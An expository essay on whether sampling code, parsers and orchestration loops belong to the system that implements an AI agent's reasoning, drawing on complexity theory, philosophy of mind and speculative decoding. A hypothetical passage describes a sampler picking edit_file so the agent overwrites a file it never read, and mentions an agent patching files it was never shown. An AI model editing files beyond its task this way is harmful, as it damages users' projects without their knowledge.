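# Whether sampling code and orchestration loops belong to the system that implements an AI agent's reasoning

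## The parts of an AI agent that run outside its neural network

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task over many steps, looking things up, running other programs and changing files. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose parameters come from training on examples. Ordinary program code outside the network picks words from the network's output, carries out the commands they spell and feeds back the results. People say the whole agent "reasons" about a bug or "chooses" a tool, but it is much less clear which of its parts do the reasoning and choosing.

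### One round of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The project is a small web shop, and the test fails because the second page of the catalogue starts one product too late. The agent resembles Ark, a small agent for teaching and research that Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, documents down to the source code. Three of its tools matter here: read_file returns the contents of a file, run_tests runs the project's tests, and edit_file changes a file. (Ark itself has no edit_file; its changes come out at the end as a single patch.)

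The agent's code first builds the network's input, called the context. The network keeps no memory between requests, so the code has to rebuild and resend the whole context each time. In Ark, the context consists of a system prompt (33 lines of standing instructions), the developer's task, any project instructions, a summary of what the agent has already read and searched, and the four most recent steps with their results. Commercial agents split this job between machines. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex CLI sends instructions, tool descriptions and conversation from the developer's computer, and OpenAI's server puts them in order and adds its own system message.

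A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the units in which the network works: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. The network takes this sequence and computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to these probabilities, which are called the next-token distribution. (The softmax step often runs in the same code as the sampler, but it is convenient to count it as part of the network.) A forward pass need not involve any randomness. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the same tokens, parameters and numerical conditions give the same probabilities.

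Say the network's output so far has opened a tool call, and the next token is the name of the tool. Real tokenizers would split these names into pieces; treat each as one token. With invented numbers, the distribution is:

- read_file: 0.55
- run_tests: 0.30
- edit_file: 0.15

The forward pass produces a probability distribution but doesn't select a tool. A short piece of code called the sampler uses the distribution to choose one token. A common method lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that read_file covers 0 to 0.55, run_tests covers 0.55 to 0.85, and edit_file covers 0.85 to 1. If a pseudo-random number generator then produces 0.62, the sampler returns run_tests; if it produces 0.40, the sampler returns read_file. A sampler can instead always take the most probable token. Settings such as temperature adjust the probabilities before the sampler chooses.

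Code appends run_tests to the context and calls the network again. The new input contains the token run_tests but no record that its probability was 0.30 or that another token had 0.55. The process repeats, one forward pass and one sampled token at a time, until a stop condition is met. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* lists the conditions for vLLM, a widely used engine for running networks on servers: a special end token is sampled, the output reaches a length limit, or a token or string on the caller's stop list appears. The engine also has a setting that makes it continue past the end token, so that token does not stop generation by itself.

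At this point, the tool call is only text. A parser extracts the tool's name and arguments, and other code runs the tool. In Ark, run_tests always executes the same command, pytest, so the network's output has no influence on how the tests run. The test report goes into the agent's record of its steps and then into the next context, which completes the round. Ark repaired a bug of this kind with six tool calls in 18 seconds.

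### The control code and what it receives

The orchestration loop is the code that calls the network repeatedly, reads its output, runs tools, feeds back results and decides whether to continue. It can be very short; Ark's takes 18 lines. In the agent that *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) examines, the loop ends when the network's output contains no tool call, when a fixed budget of rounds runs out, or after 30 minutes. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) distinguishes this inner loop from the "loops" that practitioners have recently begun to write around whole agents, which specify when an agent starts, what counts as success and when to give up.

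Control code here means all the program code outside the network that helps determine how the agent's reasoning proceeds, from the sampler to the orchestration loop. The table lists the parts that the example passed through, with the network added for comparison. It also lists the token mask, which applies only to some requests. The mask sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the sampler picks a token.

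| Part | Who writes it | Learned or hand-written | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context builder | The agent's developers, partly the network's provider | Hand-written | Task, instructions, record of earlier steps |
| Network | The provider, through training | Learned | The tokens in the context |
| Token mask | Developers of the engine or of an outside library; the caller sets the rule | Hand-written | The rule, and the tokens since the output began |
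| Sampler | Developers of the engine; caller or provider picks the settings | Hand-written | Scores for the next token, settings, a random number |
| Stop check | Developers of the engine | Hand-written | Latest token, output text, length so far |
| Tool-call parser | Developers of the engine or the agent | Hand-written | Output text, sometimes token numbers |
| Tool runner | The agent's developers | Hand-written | Tool name and arguments, project files |
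| Orchestration loop | The agent's developers | Hand-written | Parsed request, tool result, number of rounds |

Control code is not always literally "hand-written". Codex, a coding agent, generated almost all of Ark's code, and Valente reviewed it. Control code differs from the network because it consists of explicit instructions that a person can read and change one at a time, regardless of who or what wrote them, whereas the network's behaviour comes from parameters fitted during training.

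An agent's neural network and the code that runs outside it have to match. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely developers use coding agents, notes that training includes practice at emitting tool calls in a structured format. The parser has to handle that format, which differs between families of networks, so vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists a separate parser for each of a few dozen families. The server's operator selects the parser by name.

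As the last column of the table shows, only the token mask and the sampler operate on the probabilities. vLLM's parser interface passes only text and token IDs, so a parser cannot distinguish a `run_tests` generated with probability 0.30 from one generated with probability 0.99. The sampler receives all the probabilities but no information about the catalogue, the test or the difference between reading a file and overwriting it.

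Engineers call the software around the network, including prompts and tools, the harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, define it as everything except the model, and sum up an agent as "model plus harness". This formula obscures a good deal of control code. An agent's developer normally reaches "the model" through a service that takes a request and returns text, as Bolin points out, and that service also contains the tokenizer, the sampler, the stop check and often the parser. So when Barbaste and colleagues write that the model supplies the intelligence, it is not obvious whether the sampler counts as part of the model or part of the harness.

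### The agent loop in symbols

Hydari and Iqbal give a compact model of the whole process. At round r the agent is in a state

S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, Tools_r, E_r)

where G is the user's goal, C_r the conversation so far, M_r stored or retrieved material, Tools_r the available tools and E_r the condition of the environment (files, databases, the clock). One round then has four steps:

Y_r ~ D_λ(P_θ(· | S_r))

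A_r = Parse(Y_r)

O_r = ℰ(A_r; E_r)

S_{r+1} = Update(S_r, Y_r, A_r, O_r)

P_θ is the network with parameters θ. D_λ is the decoding procedure, which applies the sampler with settings λ repeatedly until the output Y_r is complete. Parse turns that output into an action A_r. ℰ is the response of the tools and the outside world, which depends on the action and the state of the environment, and O_r is the observation returned. Update writes everything into the next state.

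In the example, G is the repair of the test, Y_1 is the text of the tool call, A_1 is run_tests, O_1 is the failure report, and S_2 is the old state with that report added. D_λ contains an inner loop that produces one token at a time, and this runs inside an outer loop that produces one action at a time. A small difference in the inner loop can lead to a larger one in the outer loop. If the random number had been 0.40, A_1 would have been read_file, O_1 would have been a page of source code, and the network would have started round two with a different context.

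The tilde in the first line means the output is drawn at random. If the random number generator's state and the numerical conditions are also fixed, the line becomes an ordinary function and the run repeats exactly.

P_θ is the only one of these symbols that refers to the network. D_λ, Parse and Update are control code, and so is the step that converts S_r into a sequence of tokens, which Hydari and Iqbal leave implicit.

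### Implementing a computation

"Implement," as used in asking which parts implement the agent's reasoning, is a term from the theory of computation. An abstract computation is a set of states with rules for moving between them. A physical system implements it when the system's causal structure mirrors those steps.

A station turnstile is about the simplest example of a physical system that implements a computation. The computation has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks the turnstile. A push when it is unlocked lets one person through and locks it again, and a push when it is locked changes nothing. A metal turnstile implements this computation if its physical conditions can be paired with the two states so that, whenever the rules lead from one state to another, the condition paired with the first brings about the condition paired with the second. The pairing must also hold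 for pushes that nobody makes. If nobody touches a locked turnstile all night, it must still be true that a push would have left it locked. Without that requirement, even a drifting cloud would count as implementing the computation, since anyone could label its successive positions "locked" and "unlocked" after the fact.

In an agent, the chips that run the network implement a function from token sequences to probabilities. Those chips and the sampler's code together implement a random process from prompts to texts. With the parser, the tools and the loop added, the larger system implements a process that leads from a failing test to a repaired program. Because all three descriptions are true, the idea of implementation cannot by itself locate the reasoning. We can use it to determine which parts belong to a computation only after we specify the computation. It still excludes a few things,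 such as the one line of the 18 in Ark's loop that prints the current action on the screen, because no later state of the agent depends on that line.

### Cause, background condition, constituent

A process can depend on something as a cause, a background condition or a constituent. When a grandfather clock strikes noon, one cause is that someone wound it on Sunday. The level floor is a background condition. The clock needs it to run, since the pendulum would stop on a sloping floor, but the floor is not one of its working parts. The gears, hammer and bell are constituents, the working parts whose movements together make up the striking.

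A clock won't strike noon without winding, a floor to stand on or a hammer. If a process would not have happened without something, that thing mattered to the process, but it may or may not have been part of it.

Whether a part belongs to a mechanism also depends on the process in question. A clock's hammer is part of the mechanism that strikes the hour but not of the one that keeps time, because the clock keeps time just as well with the hammer tied back.

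Electric power and cooling are background conditions, the developer's typed request is a cause, and the forward pass is presumably a constituent of the agent's reasoning, if there is any reasoning at all. The sampler, the parser and the orchestration loop are harder to classify, and engineers' own labels for them support different answers. Valente, using a classification by Rombaut, describes the loops of Ark, Codex CLI and OpenCode as driven by the language model. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, has six phases, and in the one called "Decide", code routes the network's output to a tool or to final delivery.

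### The question and what hangs on it

In a given agent, which parts of the control code belong to the mechanism that does the reasoning, and which are only causes or background conditions?

On one view, the reasoning takes place only in the network, and the control code supplies its inputs and carries out its outputs. On another, the whole running agent reasons, and the sampler and the loop are parts of what does the reasoning. Sceptics about both views hold that neither the network nor the agent reasons or chooses anything, so there is only a computation to describe.

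The answer affects what a benchmark score measures. With gpt-5.4-mini, a commercial network from OpenAI, Ark solved eight of ten small programming tasks with one attempt at each. During development, Valente had tried two open networks from the Qwen family and found their performance generally unsatisfactory, partly because they often didn't follow the agent's required format. An agent's performance therefore depends on its network, but *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can also alter the agent's behaviour fundamentally, even if the network stays the same, by changing which tools are available, how the agent manages its context and when its loop ends.

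How much the harness contributes is less certain. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and others in which software automatically revised a harness that began with a single command-line tool. The revised harness reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real projects. The improvement came from the tools, the intermediate software and the long-term memory, and not from the system prompt alone. They also cite an agent of roughly 100 lines whose developers report results in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. Those figures are self-reported and come from different networks and dates, so they show little more than that a very small harness can do well.

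An agent's score measures its network and harness together. If the loop is part of what reasons, the score measures the right thing, and two networks under different harnesses are two different reasoners. If only the network reasons, the score also depends on how good the harness is, and the harness sometimes corrects the network's mistakes. Ark's code, for example, recomputes wrong line counts in the patches the network produces, and a corrected patch can pass a test that the original would have failed.

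Whether the sampler and loop count as part of the reasoning system also affects which part of an agent is considered responsible for an output. Suppose the random number had been 0.91. The sampler returns edit_file, and the agent overwrites a file whose contents have never been in its context. The network gave that token the lowest probability of the three, but the random draw selected it. Someone had configured the sampler to draw randomly, and the loop ran the command without checking it. Someone trying to prevent a repeat could retrain the network, change the sampler's settings or add a rule to the loop, and will probably start with whichever part seems to have made the choice. When Valente found patches to files that the network had never been shown, the remedy was to add another line to the system prompt.

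## Stating which process is to be explained

An agent runs several processes at once, like a clock that both strikes and keeps time, and these processes don't all have the same working parts. One of the agent's processes is also part of another.

The repair of the web shop includes processes of three lengths. The shortest is a single prediction, such as the one that gave run_tests a probability of 0.30. It ends before the sampler starts, so the sampler cannot be part of it. A chain of reasoning is longer. The agent may write a few hundred tokens about where the second page should start before it names a tool, and each token must be predicted, chosen by the sampler and added to the context. The longest process is the completed task, which runs from the developer's request to a passing test and includes the file reads, the test reports and the check that decides whether to start another round.

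"The agent reasoned its way to the fix" could refer to any of these processes. If one person means the prediction and finds no control code in the reasoning, while another means the whole task and finds a good deal of it, they may not actually disagree.

### Five cups and a thousand swaps

Results from the theory of computation show that a chain of predictions differs from a single prediction in more than length. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone makes 1,000 swaps, each exchanging the cups in two named positions. The problem is to find the final order of the cups.

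Anyone can solve this with pencil and paper by writing down the new order after every swap. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every step.

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel and passes its results to the next. A longer list of swaps gives each layer more to process but adds no layers, so the number of operations that can build on one another in a single pass stays the same.

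Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that if a transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a simple kind of circuit can do whatever the transformer does in one forward pass. The circuit has AND, OR and NOT gates, plus threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and the number of layers stays the same for all lengths. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC0.

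The five-cup problem probably lies outside TC0. David Barrington proved in 1989, in terms of permutations of five objects, that it is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1. Circuits for NC1 use gates with two inputs and may get deeper as the input grows, though only in proportion to the logarithm of its length. If TC0 circuits could solve the cup problem, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion is conditional:

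If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer can give the right final order in a single pass for lists of swaps of every length.

(Five is the smallest number of cups for which this argument works. With four, threshold circuits of constant depth are enough.)

A fixed network may be able to handle 1,000 swaps. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reaching a single rearrangement after ten rounds. If each round takes a few layers, an 80-layer network has enough. But if the assumption holds, no fixed network can handle arbitrarily long lists of swaps.

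Intermediate tokens remove this obstacle. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers that produce tokens and take them back in as input before they answer. If the number of these tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer with a small change in how it normalises its internal values can recognise every regular language. These are the yes-or-no problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once. Cup tracking is one of them, with one state for each of the 120 orders. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

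Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for arithmetic and linear equations, on the same unproved assumption. A fixed-depth network that answers directly must grow faster than any polynomial as the problems get longer, but a network of constant size can solve them by writing out the solution line by line. In their experiments, small transformers trained to write out their steps got nearly everything right, while those trained to answer directly did much worse as the problems got harder.

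In the cups example, the network would write the new order after each swap, using five tokens each time. That would take 5,000 tokens and 5,000 forward passes, and each pass has to do little more than look up one of the 1,200 entries.

All of this requires something to pick a token and put it back into the input. The proofs assume about the simplest possible device, which always appends the highest-scoring token. A person could do this by hand. The theorems therefore show that a chain of unlimited length needs feedback, but not that it needs random draws. They also leave open whether whatever supplies the feedback is a constituent or a background condition, like the level floor a clock needs.

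The sampler can still determine whether the chain succeeds. Suppose the network always gives the correct new order a probability of 0.999, and a single mistake ruins the result. A sampler that draws at random has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of getting through all 1,000 swaps. A sampler that always takes the most probable order makes no mistakes, even though the network assigns the same probabilities.

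### Why Schuurmans kept the outside code simple

If feedback adds so much, the code outside the network might be doing the real computing. Dale Schuurmans designed an experiment to address this worry. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), he connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google network, to an external memory and had the two together simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program if it has enough storage. He did not change the network's parameters, and used prompts to make it follow the machine's rules. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, so there are few enough cases to check each one.

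Schuurmans deliberately limited the outside code to storing and fetching strings and matching simple patterns. If he had written it in an unrestricted programming language, the code could have simulated the Turing machine without the network. Because the code was so limited, the network had to supply the rule that turns one state into the next.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) also removed the separate memory. They used a form of generation in which the network's window moves along a long text while each new token is added to the end. With this form of generation, a system of 2,027 simple rewriting rules is enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. They found a single system prompt that made gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply every rule correctly, with a sampler that always took the most probable token.

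These results are good evidence that the network can do the computing that matters, but they don't rule out that the outside code is part of the computer. A deterministic network with a limited context can respond to only finitely many inputs, so by itself it is no more powerful than the turnstile, though far larger. To be more powerful, it needs storage that can grow and something to move its context window along that storage. Storage can be part of a computer even if it only holds symbols, as a Turing machine's tape does.

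The results also do not carry over directly to a coding agent, because its outside code is not restricted in this way. If the agent writes a Python program to track the cups and the tool runner executes it, the Python interpreter does the tracking. Success on the task is then only weak evidence of what the network could have computed with plain feedback.

### What lasts from one step to the next

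Philosophers who look for minds in language models usually ask what persists through a conversation, rather than what the models can compute. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, Jonathan Birch (2025) thinks almost nothing persists. One step of a conversation may run in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and only the text connects them. He considers this link far too weak to sustain a lasting mind, and concludes that users who seem to meet one are under an illusion.

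If, as Birch holds, the only candidates for a mind are single forward passes and the physical machines that run the network, then the sampler and the loop belong to no mind. They carry text from one short-lived candidate to another, which Birch compares to a doctor taking over a patient from a colleague's notes. But this concerns who, if anyone, does the reasoning, and reasoning may still extend over the steps. The two doctors are different people, yet the diagnosis they reach between them may be a single piece of work that the notes helped to produce.

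Keeling and Street (2026) object in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the comparison fails when both steps use the same network. Two copies of a network are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories, and the case for continuity is much better in that situation.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give a mechanical reason to think that Birch underrates the link. For every token it processes, a transformer computes vectors (lists of numbers) at each layer, and later tokens draw on them through a mechanism called attention. Beckmann and Butlin call these connections attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, an open network from Meta, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 of them:

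8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000

A head is a unit within a layer that fetches information from earlier positions. Each stream carries 128 numbers, for a total of over eight million, while the sampler adds a single token.

Some of this material resembles a plan. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lindsey and others in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, had to write a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". The internal feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the network had produced any of the second line. Attention then carried the feature forward, and the line ended in "rabbit".

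The cup problem needs written tokens, even though attention already carries so much forward, because attention never moves information down to lower layers. A result computed at layer 60 for one token is available at later tokens only to the layers above 60. To reach the bottom of the stack again, it has to come out at the top and become a token. The streams therefore add much continuity but no extra depth, and the theorems hold with or without them.

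The eight million numbers are also less independent of the text than they seem, because the same network can rebuild them almost exactly from the transcript. It often does so when a conversation moves to another server. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the only substantive difference from the original run is then that the tokens come from the transcript instead of the sampler. They allow that either a new individual begins on the new server by repeating its predecessor's history, or one individual continues after an interruption. On both readings, the streams contain results already computed from the transcript and no additional information about the past, so the transcript matters more than one might infer from the number of streams.

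The rebuilding is the part of their account that matters most for control code. A network can return to the state it was in halfway through a chain of reasoning without any sampler running. On this view, the sampler helped produce the chain but is not part of the states that persist. The streams work the same way for text that a user typed, so nothing in them marks a token as one that the agent "chose".

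An agent's context builder has a bigger role than the sampler here. When Beckmann and Butlin argue for continuity across servers, they assume that the new server gets the same transcript. When Ark's code moves an early step into its summary, the text changes, and so do the vectors the network computes for everything after that point. How much of a plan survives from round to round then depends partly on what the hand-written code keeps.

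Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, gives more weight to that kind of handover. He compares four candidates for the thing a user talks to: the network as an abstract function, a particular piece of hardware that runs it, a virtual instance, and a thread. A virtual instance is the network as it runs in one conversation, regardless of where the hardware is. A thread is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before, even if the service switches to a different network partway through. In 2025 Chalmers favoured threads.

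The code that passes the conversation from one model instance to the next holds a thread together. Without it, there would be several instances but no thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, in reply to Birch, compares a thread to an online shopping cart. The cart remains one cart while several servers run it, because software keeps its record consistent. It does not follow that the handover code takes part in the thread's thinking, just as the software that maintains the cart does not choose what goes in it.

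Beckmann and Butlin reject threads because a new network cannot use the old one's vectors. If a different network takes over after "His hunger", it may work toward ending the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". They would count two successive minds where Chalmers counts one interlocutor. On their view, a routing rule, which is control code, can therefore affect how many minds there are without being part of any of them.

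### The case for the whole agent

Some writers give control code a larger role than connecting one step to another, which is all it has had to do so far. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, start from language agents, which are programs that store beliefs, desires and plans as sentences and use a network to process them. Their main example is a simulated town built by Park and colleagues (2023), where each inhabitant has a long file of memories. The file is too long for the network to process at once, so a retrieval function ranks its entries by a weighted sum of importance, recency and relevance, and only the top entries influence what the inhabitant does next.

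Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a stored sentence is a belief or a desire because of how the architecture uses it. "The bakery is full of customers" is a belief if the code supplies it as a fact about the town, and a desire if the code supplies it as something to bring about. The words and the network are the same in both cases. If this is right, an account of the network alone leaves out what makes a stored sentence a belief.

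Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further in discussing consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for entry to a central workspace, which then broadcasts it to specialised modules. The town's inhabitants don't fit the theory, because all their information goes into one file without having to compete. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore sketch an arrangement with separate modules for perceptions, beliefs, and desires and plans. A function regularly fills the workspace with, say, the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 best-ranked entries from the other modules. This requires no change to the network, so if the theory is correct, new control code alone could make a non-conscious agent conscious.

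The argument rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on its role and not on what fills that role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept the consequence that it wouldn't matter if some of an agent's cognitive capacities were "realized by hand-coded algorithms". A reader who rejects functionalism has no reason to agree with them. They also write that the network performs all of the relevant information processing in a language agent. This is hard to reconcile with a retrieval function that adds up scores and sorts memories, unless "relevant" refers to what happens within each call to the network.

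Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) draw the boundary more systematically in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. Their framework, CoALA, borrows from older AI programs such as Soar, which stored rules for action and ran a decision cycle of proposing actions, evaluating them and carrying out the best one. CoALA describes a language agent in the same terms. It divides the agent's procedural memory, or know-how, into an implicit kind in the network's parameters and an explicit kind in the agent's code, which includes prompt templates, parsers and the decision procedure.

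This rests on an argument from the history of computing that an algorithm needs both rules for rewriting text and control flow, which determines when each rule applies. Sumers and colleagues give three rules that divide a row of strokes by five. One inserts a marker, one moves the marker past five strokes and adds a stroke to the quotient, and one stops. For eleven strokes, the result is two, remainder one. But if the stopping rule takes priority over the rule that moves the marker, the same rules halt as soon as the marker is in place, and the result is zero, remainder eleven. It would therefore be strange to leave the order of the rules out of an account of how the system divides.

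This applies only partly to agents. As Sumers and colleagues say, a network's parameters already rank the possible continuations of a text, which is a simple form of control flow. So the network supplies much of the control flow itself, and how much the loop adds varies between agents. Ark's loop adds very little, because it just continues until the network stops calling tools. An agent whose code proposes five plans, scores them and discards four has far more of its control flow outside the network.

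CoALA also separates reasoning from deciding. It uses "reasoning" for an action in which the network processes the contents of working memory and adds to them. The decision procedure, which is the top-level program, chooses which action to take. An engineer using this framework could therefore consistently say that the network does the reasoning and that code runs the decision-making. However, these labels organise designs, and calling a parser "memory" doesn't make it part of a system.

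### When two sides explain different things

Keeling and Street argue that Birch makes a category error when he looks for the mind of a chatbot character inside the network that produces it and finds nothing there that lasts. They think the character is a pattern in the exchange between user and network, and that it is real if it lets us predict the conversation better than any lower-level description does. Both sides can accept the same facts about data centres and transcripts and still disagree about whether a pattern that supports good predictions is enough for a mind. Further study of the hardware will not settle that. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, calls the search for the interlocutor's physical location a dead end, as one would expect if people look for a location before agreeing on which process to explain.

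Arguments about samplers also go wrong when the two sides are explaining different processes. An engineer explaining why run_tests had a probability of 0.30 says the sampler is obviously not part of the reasoning, because the network had already processed the failing test when it produced its probabilities. Another engineer, explaining how the agent got from a failure report to a patch, says the sampler obviously is part of the reasoning, because the agent would never get past its first token without it.

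It helps to ask each of them where their process starts, where it ends and what would count as its going wrong.

| Process | Starts with | Ends with | One way it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction | A context | Probabilities for the next token | The right tool gets a low probability |
| A chain of reasoning | The context at the start of a round | A finished answer or tool call | An unlucky draw derails a calculation |
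| A completed task | The developer's request | The end of the last round | The budget of rounds runs out before the tests pass |

When the sampling code draws an unlucky token, the chain of reasoning fails even though no prediction in it failed. Similarly, when the agent runs out of budget, the task fails even if every chain of reasoning was sound.

The evidence that an agent reasons limits which row a person can pick. Without some limit, anyone could exclude the sampler by defining reasoning as what happens in a forward pass. People credit coding agents with reasoning largely because the agents solve problems in which each step depends on the one before. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed network can solve all such problems in one pass, so a person who relies on that general ability must mean at least a chain of passes. The "rabbit" feature, which was active before the line began, supports a claim about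 the network that doesn't involve the sampler. If the evidence is that the agent found the bug only after a test report ruled out its first guess, the process has to include running the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes this last requirement in its definition of an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and adapts.

The chain is the best default reading of "the agent's reasoning". It covers what people usually have in mind when they read an agent's working, and it leaves open whether the sampler belongs to the system, whereas choosing a single prediction would exclude the sampler from the start. When the claim is that the agent fixed the bug, the process to explain is the completed task. Derek Shiller, who argues for the network alone, recommends this general order of work, which he calls "patterns-first". It means identifying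 the pattern of activity that matters before looking for whatever physically carries it out. A sceptic who doubts that any of these processes is reasoning can follow the same order without using the word "reasoning", because each process is still a computation whose working parts we can look for.

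## Setting aside code changes that leave the computation the same

Once we have chosen the chain of reasoning as the process to explain, we still have to decide how much detail to describe it in. A server can run the same chain while storing intermediate results or recomputing them, having a second network do some of the work, or rounding its numbers more coarsely. If all the extra code for these methods counted as part of the reasoning, the agent would gain new parts whenever an engineer used one of them to make the server faster.

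### Same answers and same method

Suppose two pupils add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them one at a time, and the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and both methods work for any other stopping point, so the pupils compute the same function using different algorithms.

The vision scientist David Marr drew this distinction in his book *Vision* (1982), which separates three levels of explanation. The computational level specifies what function a system computes and why, the algorithmic level specifies the steps and how the system represents its data, and the implementation level specifies the physical parts that carry out the steps. The two pupils match only at the computational level. If a third pupil adds the numbers one at a time on an abacus, her method is roughly the same as the first pupil's, and only the physical means differ. Philosophers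 use the term multiple realisation for the fact that one computation can run in very different materials, just as a turnstile can be all metal or mostly electronics.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted to know when a computer program explains how a person thinks. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he called a program weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Timing can help distinguish the two kinds of equivalence. The pupil who adds one at a time needs about ten times as long to reach 1,000 as to reach 100, while the pupil who multiplies needs hardly any longer.

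An agent that draws tokens at random needs a slightly different standard, because it can give different outputs to the same request. Two such agents compute the same function if, for every context, each possible output has the same probability in both. Two fair coins meet this standard even when one lands heads and the other tails.

### A second network that drafts tokens

Generating text with a large network is slow because every token needs its own forward pass. But a transformer can process many tokens in parallel, so checking five proposed tokens takes about as long as producing one. Speculative decoding therefore uses a small, fast network, called the draft model, to propose the next few tokens. The large network then computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass, and a short piece of code accepts or rejects the proposals in order. At the first rejection, the code discards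 the remaining proposals and draws a replacement token.

Call the large network's distribution p and the draft model's distribution q. The code accepts a proposed token x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the distribution

r(x) = max(p(x) − q(x), 0) / Σ_y max(p(y) − q(y), 0)

which contains only the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely. In the web-shop example, p gives read_file, run_tests and edit_file probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. Suppose the draft model gives them 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. It proposes run_tests too often, so the code accepts that token only 0.30/0.50 = 60% of the time. It always accepts the other two. The total chance of acceptance is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.80. In the remaining 0.20 of cases, the replacement comes from the distribution (0.75, 0, 0.25).

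| Token | p | q | Proposed and accepted | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_file | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.55 |
| run_tests | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| edit_file | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.15 |

The totals are exactly the large network's probabilities. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that this always happens. A token x can come out in two ways. The draft model may propose it and the code accept it, which has probability

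q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Adding this up over all tokens gives the total chance of acceptance, β. The chance of a rejection is therefore 1 − β. That is also the sum at the bottom of the formula for r, because p adds up to one and max(p − q, 0) is the part of p that min(p, q) leaves over. So the chance that x comes out as a replacement is

(1 − β) · r(x) = max(p(x) − q(x), 0) = p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))

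The two chances add up to p(x). *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the result from one token to whole texts by induction. If the text so far has the right probability, and the next token has the right probability given that text, the longer text does too.

Nothing in the proof requires a good draft model. *LoopSpec* (2026), which has a network draft for itself, points out that the guarantee holds for any valid q. Even a draft model that proposed edit_file every time would leave the totals in the table unchanged. The code would reject it 85% of the time and draw one of the other two tools. The cost of a bad draft is speed, because the acceptance rate depends on how closely q approximates p, as *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains. If the draft model proposes four tokens and each has a 0.80 chance of acceptance once the ones before it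 have passed, the large network produces on average

1 + 0.80 + 0.80² + 0.80³ + 0.80⁴ ≈ 3.4

tokens per pass. With a chance of 0.15, it produces about 1.2.

### Is the draft model part of the agent?

On one view, the draft model used in speculative decoding is not part of the system that implements the agent's reasoning. Engineers can replace it with any other model, or remove it, and this changes only the waiting time, not the probability of any possible course of reasoning. Hydari and Iqbal call speculative decoding a speed technique and warn against confusing it with a different reasoning algorithm.

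The case for counting the draft model as part of the system starts from what happens in an actual run. With the numbers above, the code kept the draft model's proposal for four out of five of the tokens it checked and replaced the rest. It's hard to see how something that supplies most of the text could fail to be a working part of the system that wrote it. Pylyshyn's stricter standard supports this answer. Proposing several tokens and then checking them is a different procedure from drawing them one by one, and the difference shows in the timing, since passages on which the two networks agree come out faster.

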